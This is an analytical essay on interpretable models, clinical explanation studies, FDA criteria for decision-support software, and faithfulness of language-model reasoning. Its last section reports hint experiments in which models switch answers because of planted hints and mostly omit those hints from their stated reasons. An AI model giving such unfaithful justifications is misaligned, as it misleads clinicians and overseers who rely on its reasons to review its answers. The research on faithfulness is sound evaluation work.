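The claim about faithfulness rests on the argument that an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, so nobody would need the original. This holds for an explanation that stands in for the whole model, such as a simpler model trained to copy it. But a statement about part of a model can be completely true and still much simpler than the model. For example, if a bank could show that it approves every applicant with an income above 50,000 euros and no missed payments, that rule would be an anchor without exceptions, and it would be informative even for trees of any depth.

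Such a statement is hard to establish. A bank that checks 1,000 matching applicants and finds no refusal has not shown that there are none. Programs that search for the closest counterfactual usually rely on rules of thumb, so they cannot guarantee that no closer one exists. Rudin's premise is therefore too strong as a claim about every possible explanation, but it reasonably describes the ones that organisations use.

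### Are interpretable models as accurate?

Rudin gives several examples. The three-rule model of re-arrest was about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. In a 2018 competition on credit data from the scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but an interpretable additive model did just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again brought larger gains. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

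Rudin explains this with the Rashomon set, the collection of all models nearly as accurate as the best one. Limited data usually cannot identify a single best model. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical datasets, and even if a simple model exists, it may be hard to find.

Recent benchmarks make the claim look weaker than it did in 2018. TabArena, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, introduced as a continually updated comparison, covers 51 carefully chosen tabular datasets. It includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a curve for each input and can add terms for some pairs of inputs. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full ranking of 99 entries as of October 2026:

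| Model | Type | Elo rating | Average error that the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,410 | 17% |
| EBM | interpretable additive model | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear or logistic regression | interpretable linear model | 988 | 34% |

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained on huge numbers of tables, usually artificial ones, that makes predictions for a new table without further training. The other three entries are tuned versions that combine several copies of the model. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten expected wins for every loss. LightGBM should therefore beat EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%.

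The last column shows how close each model comes to the best method on the same dataset, rather than how often it wins. By that measure, EBM is only slightly behind LightGBM. With default settings, the two have almost the same rating (1,192 for EBM and 1,184 for LightGBM). So Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees, the black boxes she mainly had in mind for such data.

The newer models are a more serious challenge. In 2025 Erickson and colleagues found that these models led only on smaller datasets, but they now rank highest overall. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. For a hospital that scores 10,000 patients a year, three points would mean 300 fewer wrong predictions. That lead may shrink in use, because TabArena leaves out data that change over time. Cheng and colleagues also report results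 on BeyondArena, a larger benchmark that includes tests on later periods and new groups. On its classification datasets, Kumo-Tabular leads LightGBM by 263 rating points, which equals about an 82% chance of winning. BeyondArena does not rank EBM.

Erickson and colleagues also did no feature engineering, the building of better variables from the raw ones. Rudin's objection to fixed datasets applies here, because the benchmark compares models at the point where her process of reading, correcting and refitting would begin. But that process takes skilled people and time, and an organisation could also use some of the improvements in a black box.

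A lender or hospital has to compare models on its own records, because average results cannot settle which model will work best there. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 combinations of interpretable method and task on 216 datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. For choosing between two categories, as in most decisions about loans or bail, no method was reliably best, and dataset properties did not predict which method would do best. The comparison left out black boxes, but the paper cites a study of additive models that found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets.

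The distinction between accurate and interpretable models may also blur. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that takes a new table and produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. People can read the additive model that makes the predictions, although the network that produces its curves is opaque.

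### What a readable model is worth

The best-known example in favor of interpretable models is a pneumonia risk model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The model had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients with pneumonia more intensively and more of them survived. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had kept earlier ones alive. Accuracy tests on other patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since their records contained the same pattern. Because the model was additive, doctors could see the asthma term and correct it without changing the rest of the model.

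The example is weaker evidence against post-hoc explanations than people often assume. A SHAP chart for an asthmatic patient would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, and an alert doctor might have objected. Rudin similarly concedes that either an interpretable model or an explained one would have revealed the fault in a network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, a sign of which machine took the picture. But developers can check every term of the additive model and repair a faulty one before any patient is at risk, whereas a SHAP chart helps only if someone sees it for an affected patient and notices the problem.

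Some models that count as interpretable make sense only to technical specialists, as Hall, Cox and colleagues (2021) observe in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*. Business and legal staff can probably read short rule lists and small trees, and EBM probably falls between these and the models that only specialists understand. A loan applicant would need the simplest kind, which may not be the most accurate. Secrecy can also keep people from reading an interpretable model. Rudin infers from the documentation of COMPAS that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

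A readable model also does not settle which reasons are the right ones. If many models are equally accurate, a bank can truthfully state why its chosen model refused an applicant, even though another would have refused for different reasons or approved the application. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can rank the inputs differently. The Rashomon set, meaning the set of equally good models, therefore supports Rudin's argument about the accuracy of interpretable models, but it weakens any claim that the chosen model's reasons are the only ones the data support.

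### Should the law require interpretable models?

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a requirement that the organisation prove no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Taken literally, this is nearly impossible, because failing to find such a model does not prove that there isn't one. Rudin's weaker proposal is more practical. It would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that regulators could see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

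Both proposals have drawbacks. Interpretable models can take more expert work to build, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very small models take much longer to train. Rudin replies that this extra effort is small compared with the harm of a flawed decision about somebody's health or freedom, though she accepts that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from useful work. Complex models also leave more room for error in use. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, so if 1% of them were mistyped, over half of all its surveys would contain at least one mistake.

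The case for interpretable models is strongest when they are as accurate as the black box, because the organisation then gives up nothing except perhaps a trade secret. When the black box is clearly more accurate, Rudin's premises do not show that a patient should accept a worse prediction in exchange for an interpretable model. The FDA clears opaque devices on evidence of safety and effectiveness, which is defensible in that case but does not meet any standard that requires the true reasons for a decision.

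### Images and text

The case for interpretable models is weakest where individual inputs, such as pixels or word fragments, have no meaning by themselves. A short formula over pixels would not be interpretable even if it were accurate. Rudin accepts that deep networks have large advantages on images and proposes building some interpretability into them. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built from. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, whereas a saliency map is drawn afterwards. But the network also learned what counts as similar, so a viewer who sees that it matched two heads still doesn't know whether it used the shape, the colour or the lighting.

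Interpretable models are harder still to use for text. Leonelli agrees with Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but argues that her remedy assumed a choice that organisations often no longer have, because a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. Leonelli proposes limiting the language model's role. In a decision about whether somebody qualifies for a benefit, it would only extract facts such as income, employment and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, would then work out the result from those facts, and an applicant could challenge any link in the diagram. Leonelli admits that translating free text into the network's variables is an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads a payslip and the wrong figure is consistent with the rest of the file, the network will reach the wrong result even though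 anybody can check its steps.

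## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong recommendations

US law exempts some clinical software from device regulation on the understanding that clinicians will review its recommendations and not rely primarily on them. This review protects patients only if it sometimes changes a clinician's mind, and in the right direction. An explanation that supports the review should therefore make clinicians more likely to follow correct recommendations and to reject wrong ones than they would be without it. Neither Congress nor the FDA has set such a test, though the FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product meets the review criterion.

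For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the accuracy of clinicians who use a model is

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

Suppose a model is right for 90 of 100 patients. Without explanations, clinicians follow 80% of its correct outputs and reject half of the wrong ones, so they are right for 77 patients. Explanations make the model more convincing, so clinicians follow 90% of the correct outputs but reject only 20% of the wrong ones. They are now right for 83 patients, but they catch only two of the model's ten errors instead of five. If a trial reported only average accuracy, the explanations would look successful, even though they made clinicians more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong.

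Trust and satisfaction are even weaker evidence that explanations help clinicians catch errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box drawn around the finding and a written report. But across all the explanation methods, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses.

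Clinicians can also accept recommendations they distrust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring how well people recover from a model's errors, as well as their confidence and trust. Its first experiment revealed the prediction and the explanation in separate stages to distinguish their effects.

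### A trial with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

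Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians assess two cases without any model output, as a baseline, and six with a model's ratings for three diseases. Three of the six sets of ratings came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the ratings with explanations, which were heat maps over the X-rays, and 231 to see the ratings alone. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist. At baseline it was 73.0% (95% confidence interval, 68.3% to 77.8%).

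| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model and heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the standard model, accuracy rose by an extra 1.5 points when heat maps were shown, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. With the biased models, Jabbour and colleagues estimated that heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. At the top of that interval, heat maps would recover nearly two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased models, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. A full recovery is very unlikely, however, and heat maps may also make accuracy slightly worse.

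Clinicians can miss a model's fault even when its explanation points to it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. On one patient's X-ray, its heat map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. At least in this published example, the map pointed to the real problem, so the common criticism that saliency maps misrepresent the model does not explain the misdiagnoses.

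Part of the reason may be that nearly 67% of participants did not know models could be systematically biased, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. The researchers also thought that clinicians might need more practice with explanations, or that text might work better than images. Another possible reason is that a misplaced highlight is ambiguous. Saliency maps often miss the disease even when the network's diagnosis is right, so a clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone may assume the map is wrong and keep the diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* quotes the researchers' conclusion that clinicians may be unable to serve as a "backstop against flawed AI".

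The trial has two limits as evidence about the clinical standard. First, the clinicians answered a survey of written cases, so they could not examine the patient or ask a colleague, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Second, the software in the trial analysed X-rays, and such software cannot qualify for the exemption. Tools that do qualify work from records and laboratory values, and their explanations would look more like a bar chart than a heat map.

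### Reviews and later experiments

Other experiments give mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the model's advice when it was wrong, but in two others, clinicians trusted the model less after it explained incorrect advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 29 used images or video.

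A tally like this gives small and large studies equal weight, and some of the six that found no difference may have been too small to detect one. A pooled estimate would be better in principle, but it would have to average over very different tasks. For this reason, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, mapped 140 studies instead of pooling them. Their count looks more favourable, with 38 of the 53 studies on explanations or uncertainty reporting improvements. However, these include improvements in how interpretable clinicians found the system, and some of the systems showed confidence scores. The format mattered in 22 of the 53, because some explanations increased mental effort or made users think the model was more certain than it was.

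In a more controlled experiment, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts this experiment among the few with a low risk of bias. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant.

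Wrong recommendations can cause large drops in clinicians' accuracy, which explanations would have to prevent. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real products are probably wrong less often than the suggestions in this experiment, but rarer errors may be even harder to catch. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that automation bias can lead clinicians to reverse a correct decision they have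 already made.

Physicians did much better in a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to treat a mannequin as a patient with sepsis. Each physician examined the mannequin, read the chart and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed recommended doses, which the researchers had invented and made unsafe in a third of cases. The researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or requested a senior colleague's opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

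The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the five inputs that supposedly mattered most, the kind of list SHAP produces. The explanations do not seem to be the reason for the physicians' success. Among the 19 physicians whose eye movements the researchers could record, unsafe recommendations drew 37% more glances than safe ones, but the explanations drew no more attention when the advice was unsafe. The physicians also did not go back to the chart or the monitor to work out what was wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which reports on the same experiment, concludes that explanations did not appear to "rescue" the physicians. It also found that what physicians said about the explanations' usefulness did not match how much they looked at them. Because every physician saw explanations, the experiment can't show what would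 have happened without them.

Other features of the simulation probably mattered more. The physicians had made their own decision first, they were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme and therefore easier to recognise, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge. A physician who has just chosen a moderate dose doesn't need a ranking of inputs to see that a very large one is wrong. Subtler errors would be harder for physicians to catch, so they would be a fairer test of whether the explanations help.

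### What differed where explanations helped

Explanations have had their clearest recent success in skin cancer diagnosis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each, first with only a model's diagnosis and then with an explanation added. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for melanomas and for moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

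The network learned to produce these explanations during training, unlike heat maps computed afterwards. Dermatologists had labelled the training images with the visual features they use themselves, and the network learned to name and locate those features. It displayed only the feature predicted with the highest confidence. In an earlier experiment, Chanda's group displayed every predicted feature and found no significant benefit, perhaps because the display was confusing. Dermatologists can check these explanations, unlike SHAP values, by looking for the named feature at the marked spot.

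The explanation may still be unfaithful. The network has separate outputs for the diagnosis and for the features, so the feature given in the explanation may not be what determined the diagnosis. Such an explanation can help the reviewer by giving evidence about whether the diagnosis is right, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system would.

The result also does not show that dermatologists caught more errors. In the cases with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the model 109 times out of 753 without explanations and 95 times with them. Since the model was fairly accurate, some of the gain may have come from following it more often. Some may also have come from practice, because the same images appeared in both phases, always with explanations in the second. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because physicians remember medical images poorly.

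Timing may also matter. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief disturbances in overnight sleep recordings with help from a model. Some of the help was plain predictions, and some also included attributions, confidence scores and the model's decision threshold. When the professionals used the help to check their own finished scoring, their median performance was about 30% better with the fuller version than with the plain one. Checking afterwards took longer, however, and most participants preferred to have the model's help from the start. With only eight participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The confidence scores may also account for most of the improvement, because the study didn't test them separately from the attributions.

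A smaller experiment tested explanations of a model's uncertainty rather than of its answer. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model and a score for its uncertainty. In 12 of the 30 responses where the model was wrong, they still agreed with it. When they also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, they generally became more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones. But a change in confidence may not change a diagnosis, and the experts said their confidence rose when the explanation matched their own doubts, so they were again judging whether it was plausible.

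In all of these studies, clinicians had an independent way to check the explanation, using a visible feature of the skin, their own scoring, or their own sense of what made a case difficult. That may be why the explanations helped, but none of the studies varied these conditions one at a time. Explanations that clinicians can check may also increase reliance on both correct and wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), citations that physicians judged supportive were associated with more adoption of correct advice and less resistance to wrong advice. Kraft and colleagues point to an experiment in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to think the case through. A hospital can use such an interface without explaining the model.

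Clinicians' experience does not reliably predict whether they benefit from explanations. Kraft and colleagues cite research in which only less experienced clinicians benefited, while Chanda and colleagues found no link between experience and benefit. One study in Jackson's review found that experts who considered the explanations useful performed worse.

### Validation instead of explanation

If explanations seldom help clinicians catch errors, hospitals might do better to ask for evidence that a model works. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* by comparing models to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without agreeing on how it works. London thinks they were right to, because experience and trials showed that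 patients benefited. *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) similarly argues that current explanation methods cannot justify an individual decision, and recommends thorough validation inside and outside the hospital where the model originated. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) warns that post-hoc explanations create a false sense of understanding, and argues that regulators should concentrate on safety and effectiveness.

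The argument has three premises. Patients need recommendations to be right. A good study can measure how often they are right, or how much they help, even if nobody understands the model. And a post-hoc explanation is poor evidence that a recommendation is right, but it can make a wrong one more convincing. *To explain or not to explain?* also supports the last premise, noting that clinicians may mistake the correlations in an explanation for causes. It also reports the view that health professionals care more about making effective use of information from trustworthy sources than about fully understanding how that information was produced.

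The comparison with drugs is weaker in two respects. A tablet has the same composition in every hospital, but a model's accuracy depends on local equipment, record-keeping and treatment. The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma was accurate only while hospitals treated those patients intensively. A model therefore needs new validation when it moves or when practice changes. Drug regulators also expect trials that measure patient outcomes, whereas Strong and colleagues found that researchers usually evaluated clinicians and AI together on short-term tasks. Most models lack the evidence needed to trust them as people trust aspirin.

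A more basic reply is that validation measures accuracy across a group, but a clinician has to judge one patient. Suppose a heart-risk model is right for 92% of patients without kidney failure but only 60% of those with it. If 50 of 1,000 patients have kidney failure, overall accuracy is 90.4%, and a doctor who reads that figure will trust the model too much for those 50. The maker can publish results by subgroup, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to ask, "Were patients like mine studied?" But no study covers every combination of illnesses, drugs and circumstances.

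An attribution could help here. If a SHAP chart shows that most of the risk score comes from BNP, a doctor who knows that kidney failure raises BNP has a specific reason to doubt the score, which no average could provide. This is probably the best argument for showing attributions to clinicians. But it depends on the chart being faithful and on the doctor looking at it, and the intensive care physicians did not look more often when something was wrong. Even then, the doctor would not know how much to discount the score, because a SHAP value does not measure how the score would change if the input changed. Rerunning the model with a BNP level typical of kidney patients with healthy hearts would be more direct.

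Defenders of validation can also point out that medicine always applies group evidence to individuals. A doctor who prescribes aspirin doesn't know whether a particular patient will benefit. But the doctor usually knows who shouldn't take the drug, and clinicians often don't know which patients a model shouldn't be used for.

Explanations can also expose faults in the data that validation overlooks. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model in which a visit from a priest predicted death. The prediction may well have been accurate and would have scored well on ordinary tests, but it would hardly help a doctor decide on treatment. *Mask of Truth* describes image models that rely on irrelevant parts of the picture, which inflates their test scores and leads to poor results on data from elsewhere. Validation at another hospital would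 catch some of these faults, but only if that hospital's data did not contain the same pattern.

This reply is sound, but it supports giving explanations to developers and auditors more than to clinicians. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends looking for inputs with suspiciously high importance and comparing the main inputs behind right and wrong predictions, though it cautions that these may overlap. This work requires many cases and access to the true diagnoses, which a clinician with one patient doesn't have. Jabbour's study suggests that busy clinicians shouldn't be expected to do an auditor's job.

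The validation argument also bears on the clinical standard, because anyone who thinks that validation matters more than explanation has a reason to want fewer black-box models exempted from FDA device regulation. The agency can demand evidence before sale for software it regulates as a device. Exempt software gets no such check, and the clinician has to judge whatever evidence the maker supplies. Saying nothing about testing may also mislead users. Participants in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* were not told whether the system was experimental, and the researchers suppose that they assumed it was validated and error-free.

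### What attributions contribute to the clinical standard

An attribution supplies only a small part of the information that the FDA recommends:

| Information the FDA recommends | What an attribution can add |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Nothing |
| Inputs, how to obtain them, their relevance and the required data quality | A hint about which inputs to check most carefully |
| General approach of the algorithm | Very little, since different models can produce the same chart |
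| Data behind the algorithm | Nothing |
| Results of validation studies | Nothing |
| Relevant facts about this patient, with knowns and unknowns | How each input bore on this patient's output, compared with the baseline |

The FDA says of the last item that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. Its examples are matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, comparing them with a reference database, and ranking the options by a stated scheme. An attribution serves the same purpose less well. It can show that lactate raised the predicted risk by 25 points, but the clinician has no published criterion for checking that number. It would address the complaint about undisclosed key variables in the mammogram example, but not the complaints about the training data.

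Attributions do not reliably show clinicians which inputs are missing. If a patient has no lactate result and the software substitutes the average, SHAP may give lactate an attribution near zero. The SHAP chart then looks much the same as it would for a patient whose measured lactate was average. The software needs a separate warning that the result is missing, which a simple check on the inputs can produce without any explanation method.

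An attribution also cannot give a clinician more time to think, so it does not help an urgent tool qualify. A chart adds to what the clinician has to read, and a long list of SHAP values could add to the information overload that the FDA wants makers to avoid.

If "basis" means the sources and evidence behind a recommendation, a well-documented black-box model can meet the standard when the decision is not urgent. An attribution is then an optional aid, and it cannot make up for missing data or validation results.

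If "basis" means how the model reached its recommendation, current attribution methods do not meet the standard. Even a faithful SHAP chart does not show how the inputs combined, and clinicians have not reliably rejected more wrong outputs after seeing explanations. Most of the experiments used images, so their results are less applicable to the record-based tools that can qualify for the exemption. There is less evidence on those tools, and it is no better. An interpretable model would fit this reading of the law, but its maker would still have to find out whether clinicians notice its mistakes.

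A maker who wants to rely on attributions could test them under normal conditions of use. Clinicians would see correct and wrong recommendations, some with explanations and some without, and the maker would count how many of each kind they followed. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a useful addition to this test, false explanations created by shuffling the inputs and their contributions. The clinicians were not told about the shuffling. If clinicians treat shuffled and real explanations the same way, they are not using the explanations to review the recommendations.

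## Reasons written by language models

A language model can supply a recommendation, an argument for it and a list of references in one reply. To a clinician, this looks much more like a basis they can review than a chart of SHAP values does. But the model writes all three the same way, one word or word fragment at a time, so a wrong recommendation can come with reasons as fluent as those for a right one.

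A tool of this kind may offer four sorts of text, and each needs its own test of faithfulness:

| Text | It is faithful if | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | the steps led to the answer and omit nothing decisive | Remove a step, or add a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Justification written after the answer | it names the factors that produced the answer | Change those factors, and others it omits, and compare the answers |
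| Cited sources | the answer depended on them | Alter a source and see whether the answer follows |
| Internal activity turned into text | the activity carries that information and the model uses it | Rebuild the activity from the text, or change the activity and watch the answer |

A language model generates each word from all the text so far, so written reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first, as it does in a chain of thought. A justification written afterwards may still accurately describe what influenced the answer.

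### Hints that the reasons leave out

The most common test plants a cause that the tester knows about. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to one option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint was probably responsible, and a faithful account should mention it. The score is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasons acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

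In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning. The 498 questions covered academic subjects up to graduate-level science, and the six kinds of hint included an answer suggested by the user and a clue in the metadata. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young's study follows an earlier experiment that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

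How often a model acknowledges one kind of hint is weak evidence of how often it acknowledges another. When the hint was a suggested answer, the models acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases. Young also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The scoring is uncertain too, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 switched answers gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

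The largest gap was between the reasoning and the final answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answer texts. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short summaries that omit most of the reasoning. Either way, a clinician whose software displays only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

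Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave similar tests to three commercial models, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. The researchers then added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong:

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
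|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | almost never |

Accuracy therefore fell to 26% at best, and most of the explanations gave no sign of why. These rates cannot be compared directly with Young's, because Afolabi and colleagues counted mentions in all the explanations, including those where the model rejected the hint. They also searched for mentions by keyword, so they may have missed subtle ones.

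Clinicians do not normally give a model a hint as strong as a line stating the correct answer, but they often have a diagnosis in mind when they consult a tool, and a patient's record may contain an earlier doctor's guess. If a doctor asks whether a patient has pneumonia and the model agrees because of the question, the reply may cite the cough and the fever and leave out the doctor's own suggestion. The doctor would then mistake the model's agreement for an independent second opinion. Even a careful doctor could make this mistake, since each of the stated reasons could be true of the patient.

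### Removing a step from the reasoning

Afolabi and colleagues also removed the information cited in each step of a model's reasoning from the question, one step at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They conclude that the stated reasons often did not drive the answers, but this test is weaker evidence than the test with hints. If a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical heart tracing and a raised blood marker of heart damage, a good doctor would make the same diagnosis if any one of them were missing, so a model that used all three would look unfaithful on this test.

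The researchers add that removing steps corrected wrong answers more often than it spoiled right ones. This compares two proportions, one of which is based only on the questions the model first got wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight of those. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models when steps were removed.

Researchers also dispute what the hint test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to look for evidence of a blood clot, and the model writes down that evidence and draws its answer from it. The written steps produced the answer, but they don't show why the model looked for a clot. The paper's experiments used small models, with three to eight billion parameters, and non-medical questions.

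The objection is fair, and it matters most to a reviewer who wants to check the evidence, since a doctor can look for the clot whatever prompted the model to mention it. But the written reasoning does not help someone who needs to know why the model gave this answer, because it leaves out the one thing that would have changed the answer.

An attentive reader, such as a clinician, can spot some faults in a model's written reasons. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* (2025), which concerns identifying patients with a given condition from their records, lists two such faults: a mistake that the model later corrects without comment, and an illogical jump to the right answer. Close reading cannot reveal a cause that the model left out of its reasons.

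For some tasks, developers can make the reasoning faithful by design. Young describes a method in which the model translates a question into a short computer program, and running the program produces the answer. A clinician could check a drug dose calculation line by line. The method does not work for open-ended questions, and the model may still mistranslate the question.

### Whether a cited source supports the recommendation

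A clinician can check a citation without knowing how the model works. The source has to exist, contain the claim and apply to the patient. Suppose a tool recommends a drug for heart failure and cites a guideline that recommends it except for people with severe kidney disease. The citation is accurate, and software that compares each sentence with its source would mark it as supported, but the advice is wrong for a patient with that disease.

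Even a low error rate leaves a lot to check. If each of eight cited claims has a 95% chance of being supported, and errors are independent, the chance that all eight are supported is only 66%. The clinician doesn't know which claims are unsupported, so finding any errors may mean opening all eight sources.

Missing sources are harder to detect than bad ones. A tool might cite one trial in favour of a treatment and omit two against it, with no sign of the omission in the reply. The FDA addresses this problem in an example of acceptable software, which ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. The maker explains how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports and summarises the strength of each, including the number of patients and whether the study was randomised. The software also names the studies that most closely match the patient, so users get much more information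 than a list of links at the end of a paragraph would provide.

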